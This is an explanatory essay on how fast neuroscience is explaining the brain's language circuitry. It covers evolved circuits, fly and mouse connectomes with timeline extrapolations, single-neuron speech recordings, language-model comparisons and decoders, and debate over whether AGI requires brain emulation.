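Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved a circuit to tell a tone of 1 kilohertz from one of 10 kilohertz (Thompson, 1996, *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*). He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip on which a string of bits determines how the logic units connect. He allowed the circuit 100 logic units and no clock, although each unit reacts in a few billionths of a second, about a hundred thousand times faster than the tones. A program began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits and tested each one on the real chip. It then bred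 a new generation mostly from the better performers, with occasional mutations, and repeated the process. The last visible errors disappeared after about 4,100 generations, and the whole run took two to three weeks.

To see which units mattered, Thompson froze as many as he could without harming performance. Only 32 had to stay active. Some of those had no wired path to the output, but freezing one of them made the circuit perform much worse. He suspected they affected their neighbors through the power supply or electromagnetic fields.

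With considerable effort, engineers later explained most of how this circuit works. They found that it goes still during each high pulse of the tone, yet within 200 billionths of a second after the pulse ends, it gives the right output for the pulse's length. They worked out how the circuit amplifies some tiny leftover difference into a steady output, but could not find what physically holds that difference. The effect vanished in simulations and when they rebuilt the circuit from separate chips.

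Selection had produced in real hardware what Changizi worries about, a circuit that doesn't make complete sense in terms of its logic units. But the conditions were very narrow, since every candidate ran on the same corner of one chip in one laboratory. The finished circuit worked across the ten-degree temperature range it had evolved in and made errors outside it. When Thompson moved the circuits to another part of the chip, the best one scored about 7 percent lower, and it took another 100 generations of evolution to restore perfect performance. Brains have to work in far more varied conditions. Thompson planned to evolve circuits on several chips at different temperatures, hoping to get designs that worked on all of them.

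A designed chip poses a different problem, because it is known to have a tidy explanation and the only question is whether the usual methods would find it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard tools of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed its 3,510 transistors and all their connections accurately enough for a simulation to run the original games. Jonas and Kording treated the startup of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as three behaviors of an animal.

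They began with the equivalent of brain damage, removing one transistor at a time. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The other 385 mattered to some games but not to others. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as part of an addition, that one game happened to need and another didn't, so it would be misleading to call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors".

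Other methods gave similarly misleading results. Some transistors switched more or less often depending on the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, as a neuron in the visual system might, though none of them had a direct role in setting that brightness. An algorithm sorted the transistors into several types by their connections, although the chip physically has only one type. A statistical test for influence between regions correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers temporarily, affect the accumulator, where results collect, but in one game it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. The most successful analysis reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some of which matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Even together, these results fell short of what an engineering student learns about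 how a processor works.

Jonas and Kording admitted that a brain isn't a processor and that they had only watched games start up. They had not designed experiments to isolate one operation, as neuroscientists often try to do. They thought a search for the circuit that adds numbers might succeed if the investigator already understood binary arithmetic and could control the inputs to that part of the chip. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against collecting data and running standard analyses on it than against neuroscience in general. It also gives Chomsky's complaint some experimental support, because they had every measurement they could want but lacked the right concepts. Neither the result nor the complaint gives a basis for estimating when the brain's language circuitry will be understood.

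### The fruit fly

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from the fruit fly. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) presents a map of a female fly's entire brain. It is the first complete brain map of an adult animal that walks, flies and navigates. According to FlyWire, the project that produced the map, the brain contains 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses.

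Researchers soon used such wiring data to predict what fly neurons do. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built an artificial network with the same connections as 64 cell types in the pathways flies use to see motion. The wiring data showed which cells connect but not how each cell behaves, so they filled in those unknown values by training the network to detect motion in video. The simulated cells' activity then agreed with recordings from real flies in 26 earlier studies, none of which the team had used in training.

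Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated nearly the whole fly brain without training the model. Every neuron followed the same simple rule, adding up incoming signals, letting the total leak away over time, and firing when it passed a threshold. The number of synapses set the strength of each connection. When the team activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, the simulation correctly identified neurons that respond to taste and that a fly needs to start feeding. The team confirmed other predictions by activating the corresponding neurons in living flies.

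Wiring predicted far more in the fly than in the worm, likely in part because the tests were different. Randi and colleagues tried to predict the response of every neuron to every other, while the fly researchers concentrated on pathways whose function they already knew, such as those for seeing motion or starting to feed. In the motion study, the researchers even used their knowledge of the task to infer the missing properties of the cells. This fits Marder's point that knowing what a circuit does lets people judge which details matter.

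Wiring may sometimes reveal a function nobody had identified. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) inferred from connections alone that six little-understood cell types help flies see shapes, and that they respond to the orientation of what the fly is looking at. He offered this as a prediction for others to test. He also expects that biologists will soon often know far more about a nervous system's structure than about its function.

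Researchers have continued to publish maps and simulations in 2026. A map of the fly's whole central nervous system, published in *Nature* in June, suggests that many local circuits share control of behavior, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*. In September, another collaboration published a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, which contain 166,700 neurons, according to WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*.

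The San Francisco company Eon Systems said it had "uploaded" a fly, and released a video of a simulated fly brain controlling a simulated body. Within two weeks, Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her colleagues challenged the claim with what they called a digital sphinx. According to The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, they connected the worm's wiring to a simulated fly body and used deep reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to link the worm's motor neurons to the fly's legs. The result walked like a fly, but worms have no legs, so the walking cannot have come from the worm's wiring.

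Philip Shiu, who led the feeding study and is now Eon's head of engineering, accepted that the company's model is "not a full blown copy of a fly". The sphinx casts less doubt on the feeding study, in which he and his colleagues predicted which particular neurons would respond and then checked those neurons. They could not have made those predictions from a worm's wiring. Lifelike behavior is much weaker evidence, because a flexible enough training method can produce it in almost any network.

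Wiring maps of mammal brains are still far less complete. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium, a group of American laboratories, published a map of a cubic millimeter of mouse visual cortex, with more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses. Before cutting up the tissue, the researchers had recorded the activity of roughly 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos. This let them compare wiring and activity in the same animal, which nobody had done on this scale. A whole mouse brain is several hundred times larger than the mapped piece, and a human brain is more than a thousand times larger than a mouse brain.

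### How long a human map would take

A rough extrapolation from the worm and fly maps puts a map of the human brain around 2107, sooner than the centuries Miller guessed. The worm map of 1986 covered 302 neurons, and the fly map of 2024 covered 139,255, about 461 times as many. That is 8.85 doublings in 38 years, or one every 4.3 years. The human brain has 86 billion neurons, some 618,000 times as many as the fly's, so mapping it would take another 19.2 doublings, or about 83 years at the same pace.

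The calculation deserves little confidence. An exponential curve passes exactly through any two points, so two points can't show whether growth has been exponential. These two also come from different species and different technologies, and their dates depend on when particular projects happened to finish. Adding two more maps, the male fly map of 2026 and a partial fly map from 2020 with about 25,000 neurons, shows how much the result depends on which maps are used. *Mapping the mind of a fly* (Pipkin, 2020) described the partial map as the most detailed up to that time.

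| Maps compared | Doubling time | Human map |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (1986) and partial fly (2020) | 5.3 years | 2136 |
| Worm (1986) and female fly (2024) | 4.3 years | 2107 |
| Partial fly (2020) and female fly (2024) | 1.6 years | 2055 |
| Female fly (2024) and male fly (2026) | 7.7 years | 2172 |

The last row is the least meaningful, because the male map includes a nerve cord that the female map leaves out, and nobody was trying to map a larger species. Still, all four dates fall before 2200. Counting from the female fly, each doubling would have to take more than nine years for the human map to arrive after 2200. The mapping record so far gives some support to a wait of several decades or a century, but little to Miller's "centuries".

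Counting neurons probably underestimates the work, because microscopes have to image a volume of tissue, and human neurons are much larger than a fly's, with longer branches to trace. But assuming that the pace never improves would be too pessimistic. In *On connectome-body models, hype and what we can learn from simple circuits*, Jékely (2026) calculated that a project to read 70,000 genomes would need 102 years at its average rate so far, but added that the rate will of course increase.

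The map would also be only a first step, as Miller said. Jékely, who studies the nervous system of a marine worm, asks in the same slides, "If you have the connectome then what?" With a human map finished in 2107, neuroscientists would be roughly where worm biologists were in 1986, knowing the wiring but still needing to measure the signals. The map would also describe only one person's brain, after death. Even the four worms that biologists have mapped differ in some of their weaker connections, and people vary much more than worms do.

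The pace of mapping depends heavily on who or what traces the neurons. People traced the worm's neurons by eye. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* describes how deep-learning software reconstructed the fly's neurons from microscope images, and scientists and trained volunteers then corrected its mistakes. That correction began in 2019 and took years for a brain the size of a poppy seed. People could not do as much checking per neuron for a human brain, so mapping it requires software that makes far fewer errors or finds its own errors.

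AI may well supply such software. If a one-time improvement in tracing made mapping ten times faster, and growth then continued as before, the gain would be 3.3 doublings, and the map would arrive only about 14 years sooner, around 2093. If AI kept speeding up the work, so that the size of the largest map doubled every two years, it would arrive around 2062. Faster tracing would not help much if imaging became the bottleneck, because someone still has to slice the tissue and put it under a microscope.

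The mouse brain, with about 70 million neurons, will provide an earlier test. If the number of neurons mapped doubles every 4.3 years, a complete mouse map would appear around 2063. If one is ready by 2045, the doubling time since the fly map will have been about 2.3 years, and at that pace the human map would follow in the late 2060s.

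## Recordings of the human brain using language

A wiring map of a human brain is probably decades away, but neuroscientists can study language without one. They can test people who have lost part of their brain to a stroke, scan healthy volunteers as they read, and record single neurons in a few patients who need brain surgery anyway.

### Injuries and scanners

In 1861 the French surgeon Paul Broca examined the brain of a patient who had said little except "tan" for years, and found damage low in the left frontal lobe. In the 1870s the German neuropathologist Carl Wernicke studied patients with damage just above the left ear. They could no longer understand speech, and their own speech was gibberish. Textbooks turned these cases into a simple scheme, with Broca's area for producing speech and Wernicke's area for understanding it.

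Neuroscientists are still correcting that scheme. Wernicke thought his area matched sounds with their meanings, which didn't explain why his patients couldn't speak properly. National Geographic's *A New Clue to Where Speech Originates in the Brain* (2026) reports that new experiments during brain surgery suggest part of the area helps people call up a word before they say it. Hashemi (2026), in *Where Does Language Originate in the Brain?*, wrote that the finding will change the diagrams in biology textbooks. The account of Broca's area may need correcting too. PsyPost's *Your brain sequences speech in a place scientists long overlooked* reports that some patients with damage there speak normally, while others with damage to a neighboring area have marked trouble planning speech.

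Injuries are a crude guide because a stroke destroys whatever tissue a blocked artery supplied, and that tissue rarely has just one function. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) is more flexible, since it shows which parts of a healthy brain are receiving more blood. But each measurement covers a block of tissue two or three millimeters across, containing hundreds of thousands of neurons. Blood flow also takes several seconds to rise and fall, and a listener hears ten or more words in that time.

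Evelina Fedorenko, a neuroscientist at MIT, has used fMRI to separate the language areas from their neighbors. The areas lie in slightly different places in different people, so averaging many brains blurs them. Her group instead scans each person reading sentences and then strings of made-up words, and marks the spots that respond more to the sentences. These spots make up the language network, a set of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left side. In 2022 her group reported finding it in speakers of 45 languages.

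In 2011 Fedorenko and two colleagues tested the same language areas while people did arithmetic, held items in memory, resisted distractions and listened to music. The areas showed little or no response to any of these. Martin Monti and colleagues found something similar for logic in 2009. They asked people whether one sentence followed from another. Some problems depended on words like "if" and "or", while others depended on who did what to whom. The "if" and "or" problems mainly engaged areas outside the language regions.

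A scanner can miss a small group of active cells, so this evidence alone would not prove that reasoning does not use the language network. Patients with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, provide a stronger test. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men with extensive damage to the left hemisphere who could not reliably tell "The man killed the lion" from "The lion killed the man". Yet they could subtract correctly and solve problems with brackets inside brackets, which are nested a little like a clause inside a sentence.

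Not everyone with severe aphasia reasons this well, but a stroke big enough to destroy language often damages other areas too. A few clear cases are enough to show that an adult can reason without a working language network. They don't show that a child could learn to reason without one, because all three men learned arithmetic before they lost their language.

This separation makes the job of explaining the brain's language circuitry smaller, because neuroscientists can study the network without first explaining reasoning.

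### What single neurons respond to

To record the activity of individual cells, researchers need electrodes inside the skull. One recent tool is the Neuropixels probe, a silicon needle 0.07 millimeters wide that can record from 384 points along its length. Surgeons can insert one for a few minutes during an operation while the patient is awake.

Leonard, Gwilliams and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale single-neuron speech sound encoding across the depth of human cortex*, used probes to record 685 neurons in eight patients who were having surgery for epilepsy or a brain tumor. The neurons were in the superior temporal gyrus, a strip of cortex above the ear that is important for hearing speech. The patients listened to 110 different sentences, and 420 of the neurons responded. Many of these each responded to a group of sounds that speakers make in a similar way, such as "m" and "n", which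 are both made by sending air through the nose. Linguists had proposed such groups long before anyone could record a neuron during speech. Other neurons responded to the pitch of the voice or to the start of a sentence.

The team then tried to predict each neuron's activity from 44 features of the speech. The correlation between predicted and actual activity averaged 0.18, and the best was 0.55. Squaring those figures gives the share of the variation that the features explain, about 3 percent on average and 30 percent at best. Much of the rest is noise, because a neuron's response to the same input varies from one time to the next. But the features also missed some real patterns. For most neurons, the team made better predictions with an artificial network that allowed a neuron to respond to different things depending on the surrounding sounds.

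*Single-neuronal elements of speech production in humans* (Khanna, Muñoz and colleagues, 2024) describes recordings of 272 neurons in the left prefrontal cortex of five patients as they planned and spoke a total of 4,263 words. In the half second before a word, the activity of 127 neurons depended on which sounds the word contained. Some neurons changed their activity before sounds made with the lips, for example, and others before sounds made with the back of the tongue. The activity of 68 neurons reflected particular syllables, and 31 responded differently when the word had a prefix or suffix, such as the "re" in "retry".

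Using all the neurons together, the team could predict the sounds of the coming word with a score of 0.75, where guessing gives about 0.5. A score of 0.75 means that, given one word with a certain sound and one without it, the computer ranks the word with the sound higher three times in four. Predictions of prefixes and suffixes were most accurate about 0.4 seconds before the patient spoke, those of individual sounds at 0.2 seconds, and those of syllables at 0.07 seconds. The recordings tentatively support psychologists' existing theory that people choose the parts of a word before its sounds and divide the sounds into syllables last.

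In *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution*, Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons that respond to meaning. They recorded 287 neurons in 13 patients who listened to sentences, and sorted the words into nine categories, including food, animals and actions. Forty-eight of the neurons responded selectively to one or two categories. Using the activity of those 48, a computer correctly identified a word's category 36 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent by chance.

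The neurons' responses to "sun" and "son" differed more than their responses to words that sound different but belong to the same category, such as "son" and "dad", so they were not simply reacting to sound. Their responses also depended on context. The team measured selectivity with an index that runs from 0, for a neuron that responds equally to every category, to 1, for a neuron that responds to only one. When patients heard the same words in a random order, the average index for one group of neurons fell from 0.34 to 0.19. These neurons therefore apparently respond to what a word means in its sentence, though the nine categories were too broad to distinguish a carrot from a cake. Jamali and colleagues said it was still unknown how the brain combines the meanings of words into the meaning of a phrase.

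Researchers have since begun to look for that composition in single cells. In June 2026, NIH's *Researchers discover single-cell brain activity that underlies human speech* described recordings of hundreds of neurons in eight epilepsy patients during ordinary conversation. Just before a patient spoke, some neurons reflected the meanings and roles of words, while others reflected how phrases were grouped into sentences.

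Also in June, Lakretz, Friedmann and colleagues (2026), in *Modality-Specific and Amodal Language Processing by Single Neurons*, reported on more than 1,000 neurons in 21 patients who both read and heard 152 short sentences. One neuron on the underside of the brain fired about 170 milliseconds after each written word but did not react to speech. Neurons in the superior temporal gyrus responded to speech but not to written words. Some neurons in the middle temporal and inferior frontal areas responded to both, and some of these responded more strongly to questions than to statements. eLife, which published the work with an assessment, called the evidence for the paper's main claims "incomplete", partly because the team had not established how many neurons encode each feature.

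The brain areas for sound and meaning are not sharply divided. *Top-down semantic predictions align phonetic neuronal dynamics in human superior temporal gyrus* (2026) reports that, in three patients, small groups of neurons carried information about both.

In about three years, researchers have gone from finding neurons that respond to speech sounds to finding neurons whose activity reflects phrases. That is fast, but nearly all of these results are correlations, like the misleading link that Jonas and Kording found between transistors and pixel brightness. A neuron that fires more before a long phrase might help build the phrase, or it might respond to something else that long phrases have in common, such as the extra effort they take.

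### From sounds to a word

The clearest account of how neurons combine pieces of language is about sounds. In *Premotor cortex uses a compositional neural geometry to plan words*, Abramovich Krasa, Kunz and colleagues (2026) worked with two people who could no longer speak clearly because of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Both had electrodes in the brain areas that plan speech. They heard a nonsense word such as "kah-nahsh", waited, and then tried to say it.

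During the wait, the activity already reflected all the consonants in the word, including the last. The brain might do this by having a separate pattern of activity for every possible word. With four consonants and three positions, that would take 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 patterns. The team found evidence for a cheaper method, in which the pattern for the whole word is roughly a sum:

activity = (pattern for consonant 1 in first place) + (pattern for consonant 2 in second place) + (pattern for consonant 3 in third place)

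This takes only 12 patterns (4 × 3), and a speaker can use them to plan a word that nobody has ever said. In one brain area, the sum explained 57 percent of the variation in averaged activity that the team had not used to fit it, and 13 percent of the variation in single attempts.

A consonant's pattern in second place resembled its pattern in third place, with a similarity of 0.58 on a scale where 1 means identical in direction. The difference between the two patterns preserves the order of the consonants. If each consonant had the same pattern in both places, adding the patterns would give the same sum whichever consonant came first.

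This is an explanation at Marr's middle level, and the team reached it without a map of the wiring. It describes the form in which the brain stores a plan and the rule for combining the parts. It doesn't extend to sentences. When participants had to say more than one word, the activity in these areas mostly reflected the first word.

### From words to a sentence

A listener who hears "The dog that chased the cats was tired" has to remember which animal did the chasing and that the same animal was tired. The brain can't have a separate neuron for every possible sentence. *Towards a neural architecture of language* (van der Velde, 2022) cites an estimate that people could understand at least 10^20 sentences of twenty words or fewer, more than a billion for every neuron in the brain. Neurons must therefore combine words by some general method, but nobody has shown what it is.

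In *Decoding words during sentence production* (2025), ten patients with electrodes on the surface of the brain said six words, first one at a time and then in sentences. The researchers trained a computer to recognize each word's pattern of brain activity and looked for these patterns while the patients spoke in sentences. In the areas that control the mouth, the patterns appeared in the order in which the patients said the words. In the frontal lobe, a word's pattern appeared in one area when the word was the subject of the sentence and in a neighboring area when it was the object. The brain might therefore mark a word's role partly by the location of this activity. But each electrode picks up activity from thousands of neurons, and the study tested only six words.

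Coopmans, de Hoop and colleagues (2025) studied when the brain builds a phrase. In *Language-specific neural dynamics extend syntax into the time domain*, they compared three procedures that produce the same phrases at different moments. One waits until all the words of a phrase have arrived, another sets up the phrase as soon as it can predict one, and the third is only mildly predictive. The strongly predictive procedure best matched the brain activity of people listening to stories in Dutch. Earlier work in English had favored the mildly predictive one, so either speakers of the two languages parse differently or the method isn't yet reliable enough to choose between the procedures.

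Researchers can also look for rhythms in brain activity that match the structure of speech. In one method, a recording plays four syllables a second, with every two syllables making a phrase and every four making a sentence. If the speech is perfectly even, nothing in the sound repeats once a second, so researchers take a once-a-second rhythm in the listener's brain as a sign that the listener is grasping the sentences. *Intracranial mapping of linguistic structure building during listening speech comprehension* (2026) applies this method to 20 patients and reports that the main hearing area followed the syllables most strongly, while superior temporal and inferior frontal areas followed the phrases and sentences. One weakness is that nouns and verbs also recur at regular intervals in such recordings, so the brain could show the same rhythm by reacting to the kind of word, without building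 any phrases.

In Marr's terms, according to Worden's *A Unified Theory of Language* (2025), there are working computer models of the procedure for processing language, but "not yet any good description" of how neurons carry it out. This admission is somewhat more credible because Worden is promoting his own theory and had reason to claim more for it.

### A proposed mechanism

Several researchers have proposed mechanisms that might fill this gap. One of the more detailed is the ROSE model, which Elliot Murphy, a neuroscientist in Houston, published in 2024. The letters stand for representation, operation, structure and encoding. It works roughly like this:

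1. Single neurons and small groups of neurons represent basic features, such as being a noun or being singular.
2. Bursts of fast activity, at 70 or more cycles a second, turn these features into units that the brain can combine.
3. Slower rhythms group the units into phrases. The fast bursts occur at particular points in a slow wave, and this timing shows which units belong together.
4. Slow waves that travel between the frontal and temporal lobes hold the finished structure and connect it to memory and meaning.

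In the sentence about the dog, the bursts for "chased" and "the cats" would be tied to the same slow wave, which would mark them as one phrase, and "was tired" would belong to another. Poeppel and Embick asked what a phrase could be in the brain. In this model, it would be a timing relation between fast and slow activity, and no single cell or place would hold it.

There is evidence for parts of this. Murphy, Forseth and colleagues (2023), in *The spatiotemporal dynamics of semantic integration in the human brain*, recorded from 58 epilepsy patients as they read definitions, some of which described a common object and some of which described nothing in particular. When the words together described an object, fast activity in the inferior frontal area increased, as step 2 would suggest. The neurons in the Khanna and Jamali studies fit step 1 reasonably well, and the phrase rhythms fit step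 3.

But much of this evidence would fit other theories. ROSE's distinctive claim is that the timing of the slow waves determines which words belong together, and nobody has demonstrated that. A good test would be to disturb a slow wave and see whether the listener still knows the words but loses track of who chased whom. If the listener could still understand the sentence, the waves would probably be a by-product of the real mechanism.

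Van der Velde prefers a mechanism without special rhythms. He proposes that the neurons for each word stay where they are and the brain controls how activity flows between them, somewhat as a telephone exchange connects two callers. Someone who has understood "Mary lives in a home" can then immediately understand "SpongeBob lives in a pineapple", because both sentences use the same connections. Abramovich Krasa and colleagues suggest that sums of patterns could also organize higher levels of language. Researchers cannot decide between these ideas from the recordings made so far.

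### Comparisons with language models

Since about 2020, many researchers have looked for help from large language models. Inside such a model, each word of a text becomes a long list of numbers, which changes as it passes through the model's layers. To compare this with a brain, researchers give the same text to a person and a model and then look for weights that convert the model's numbers into the brain signal:

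predicted signal = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + ... + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ

Here the *h*'s are the model's numbers for a word or sentence, and the *w*'s are the weights. Martin Schrimpf and colleagues did this for 43 models in 2021, fitting the weights on 80 percent of the data and testing them on the rest. In some of the datasets, the best models predicted nearly all of the variation that could be predicted from such noisy recordings. Models that were better at guessing the next word also tended to predict brain activity better.

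In 2022 Ariel Goldstein and colleagues used the method on nine patients who listened to a half-hour podcast with electrodes on their brains. The model's numbers for a word predicted some of the brain activity that occurred several hundred milliseconds before the patient heard it, which suggested that the brain was also guessing the next word. In *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* (2025), Goldstein's team compared brain signals with each of the 48 layers of GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI language model. In Broca's area, the early layers best matched earlier brain activity and the later layers best matched later activity. This suggests that the model and the brain may go through similar stages in a similar order. *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code* (2026) takes this kind of evidence furthest, suggesting that the human language system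 and the models may have converged on a similar way of computing.

There are good reasons to doubt that. A weighted sum with thousands of adjustable weights can produce a match between two systems that merely have some information in common. Van der Velde points out that people wrote the text on which these models were trained, so it would be surprising if nothing in the models resembled the way people's brains store meanings. He also compares the models to a racing car and the brain to a bicycle. Both can cover a thousand miles, but they take very different times, which shows that they work differently. Language models similarly differ from people in needing far more sentences to learn language than anyone hears in a lifetime.

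This last point has weakened since he made it. Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues (2024) found in *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language* that models predict brain responses well even after training on only about as many words as a child hears. That makes the comparison between models and brains fairer, but it doesn't show that they use the same mechanisms.

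A more damaging result is that the match between models and the brain comes mostly from the meanings of the words. *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* (2024) compared brain responses to normal sentences with a model's responses to altered versions of them. Scrambling the words reduced the match much less than changing what the sentence was about. Neuroscientists still lack an explanation of how the brain combines word meanings.

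Some of the strong results may also come from how researchers set up the test. Brain signals change slowly, so neighboring moments look alike. Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues showed in 2024 that if researchers pick the test moments at random from the whole recording, a simple measure of closeness in time can predict the signal better than a language model. Brain activity before a word is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Neighboring words are related, so activity that reflects the last word can also carry information about the next, even in a brain that makes no predictions.

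Even a very crude model that only counts how often short strings of words occur can predict some brain signals, though few people would conclude that the brain understands language by such counting. The counts give the probability *p* of a word given the words before it. The word's surprisal is −log₂ *p*, so a word with a one in eight chance has a surprisal of 3. According to *Linguistics and Human Brain*, surprisal values from these models reliably predict the N400, a change in voltage on the scalp about 0.4 seconds after a word.

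Critics often say that this research relates one black box to another. Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, tried to answer them by replacing the model's dense lists of numbers with sparse features, only a few of which are active at a time. This could make it easier to say what a brain area responds to, but it wouldn't explain how the neurons there produce the response.

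### Turning brain signals into text

Speech decoders show even more clearly that researchers can predict language from the brain without explaining how the brain produces it. Surgeons place electrodes in the areas that control speech, and the patient tries to talk. An artificial network estimates which sounds the patient is attempting, and a language model then picks the most likely words. In 2023 a Stanford team reported a decoder with a 125,000-word vocabulary that got about 24 percent of words wrong. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis, reported one with a vocabulary of the same size that got about 2.5 percent wrong, and a man with ALS used it for everyday conversation.

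The users of those two decoders were also the two participants in the study of nonsense words. Abramovich Krasa and colleagues wrote that although the decoders worked, how neural activity encodes a sequence of sounds was still unknown. To build the decoders, engineers had needed only a reliable link between activity and sounds, which they could learn from examples.

The decoders also avoid most of the hard parts of language. The patient's brain chooses the words and puts them in order, and the decoder detects the resulting attempt to move the mouth. Its language model then corrects many of the decoder's mistakes, using grammar it learned from text. *Spatiotemporal Dynamics in Prespeech Semantic Category Decoding* (2026) points out that decoders based on sound or movement may not help people with aphasia, who may be unable to articulate speech. A decoder for them would need to detect the intended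 meaning at an earlier stage of speech production, about which much less is known.

### Why the work is slow

Researchers can't test a theory of grammar in animals the way Shiu and colleagues tested their predictions about feeding in living flies. Attempts to teach chimpanzees and bonobos a full language have failed. Researchers can study hearing, memory and control of the mouth in animals, but they have to study sentences in people.

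Researchers can also record human neurons only when a patient needs electrodes for medical reasons, and doctors decide where the electrodes go. Leonard and colleagues usually had 10 to 15 minutes with each patient. They put their probes into tissue that the surgeon was about to remove, and in almost every case the surgeons had first checked that the spot was not critical for language. Most of the fine wires that Lakretz and colleagues used were in the medial temporal lobe, which is better known for its role in memory. Because the patients have epilepsy, tumors or other disorders, their brains may not be typical.

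Spoken sentences are hard to study, even with good electrodes. *Decoding words during sentence production* explains that experimenters can't easily control what people say, and that the movements of speech disturb many kinds of brain recording. So researchers have mostly asked people to name pictures, one word at a time.

Altogether, the studies by Leonard, Khanna, Jamali and Lakretz cover about 2,200 neurons, or one for every seven million in the human cortex. Researchers don't need to record every neuron, just as pollsters don't need to question every voter. But most theories of how the brain processes sentences depend on the timing of activity across many cells, so it matters how many cells researchers can record at once. Leonard and colleagues recorded an average of 76 neurons per probe.

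Kording and a colleague estimated in 2011 that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had been doubling about every seven years. At that pace, going from 76 neurons to 10,000 would take about 50 years, and reaching a million would take nearly a century. This projection is very rough. The trend comes mostly from animals, in which researchers can already record many thousands of neurons, so progress in people depends more on safety than on inventing new instruments. How many neurons are enough is also unclear. Abramovich Krasa and colleagues used 256 electrodes per person to find the rule for combining sounds.

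### How far this supports "centuries"

Neuroscientists are still arguing about what Broca's area does, 165 years after Broca examined his patient. It would be a mistake to project that pace forward and conclude that the work will take centuries, because for most of those years researchers had no way to observe a living brain at work, let alone single cells.

The more serious reason for pessimism is that nobody has solved even one case of the central problem. A few wiring maps had been finished, so it was possible to estimate a rate of progress for them. Nobody has a neural explanation of even a simple three-word sentence, so there is no rate to extend. Solving the problem could take twenty years or more than a hundred.

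Still, the work on nonsense words suggests that the brain's procedure may be simpler than the parts that carry it out. If a similar rule covers subjects and objects, then within a few decades researchers might be able to use hundreds or thousands of electrodes to explain in outline how the brain handles a sentence. But a cell-by-cell account of one person's language network would require recording from a huge number of cells in healthy tissue that the person needs to speak, and doctors may never allow that with electrodes like today's.

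## Arguments about whether a builder needs the circuitry

The time it takes to explain the brain's language circuitry will delay artificial general intelligence only if its builders need the explanation. Some critics think builders also need a mathematical model that predicts what the brain will do. Others think a builder could succeed while knowing very little about the brain, much as a parent who knows no neuroscience can raise a child who talks.

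### An argument that AGI is impossible

The most thorough defense of the dependence claim comes from Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), argue that nobody will ever build an AGI. They don't think machines will even match the general intelligence of a crow. In simplified form, the argument is:

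1. An AGI would need intelligence at least comparable to a person's.
2. The only way to engineer such intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system in software, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts the system's behavior.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
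6. So AGI is impossible.

Step 2 is a strong form of the dependence claim because it requires a working copy of the brain as well as an understanding of it. Steps 3 to 5 replace the timing claim's "centuries" with "never".

Landgrebe and Smith define a complex system by seven criteria, which Jonathan Simon, a philosopher at the University of Montreal, lists in a review for Philosophie.ch. The system's parts and boundaries change over time. Different kinds of parts interact in different ways, and several of the basic forces of physics act at once. A steady supply of energy keeps the system from settling down. Its behavior depends on a context that also keeps changing, and averages of its past behavior are a poor guide to its future. The system is also chaotic, so small differences at the start can become large ones later.

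Chaos is the easiest of these to put into numbers. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every *T* days:

error after *t* days = (error at the start) × 2^(*t*/*T*)

If *T*, the time an error takes to double, is two days, measurements ten times more accurate would keep the forecast useful for less than a week longer, because an error grows tenfold in about 3.3 doublings. Measurements a thousand times more accurate would add about 20 days. Better instruments and faster computers therefore extend the forecast very slowly.

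Landgrebe and Smith apply the same reasoning to conversation, as the computer scientist Saba (2022) explains in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, a review with the same title as their book. A remark's meaning depends on the earlier remarks and on the context the speakers have built up. Nobody can predict the replies, so nobody can specify the context in advance, and no set of past conversations can prepare a machine for the next one. Landgrebe and Smith also consider mastery of language both necessary and sufficient for AGI, so a machine that can't master conversation can't be an AGI.

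Landgrebe and Smith kept the core argument in the second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025) and extended it to large language models. Those models now hold long conversations on almost any subject, which is hard to reconcile with the claim about training data.

### Is the mathematics impossible or only unknown?

Saba called the book perhaps the strongest argument ever made against human-level AI, but he doubted its conclusion. He wrote that "never" is a very long time, and that mathematicians may yet discover the mathematics that mental processes require.

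William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, develops this objection in detail in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024). He distinguishes the claim that nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modeling complex systems from the claim that no such method can exist. Landgrebe and Smith need the second claim, but in Rapaport's view they have evidence only for the first.

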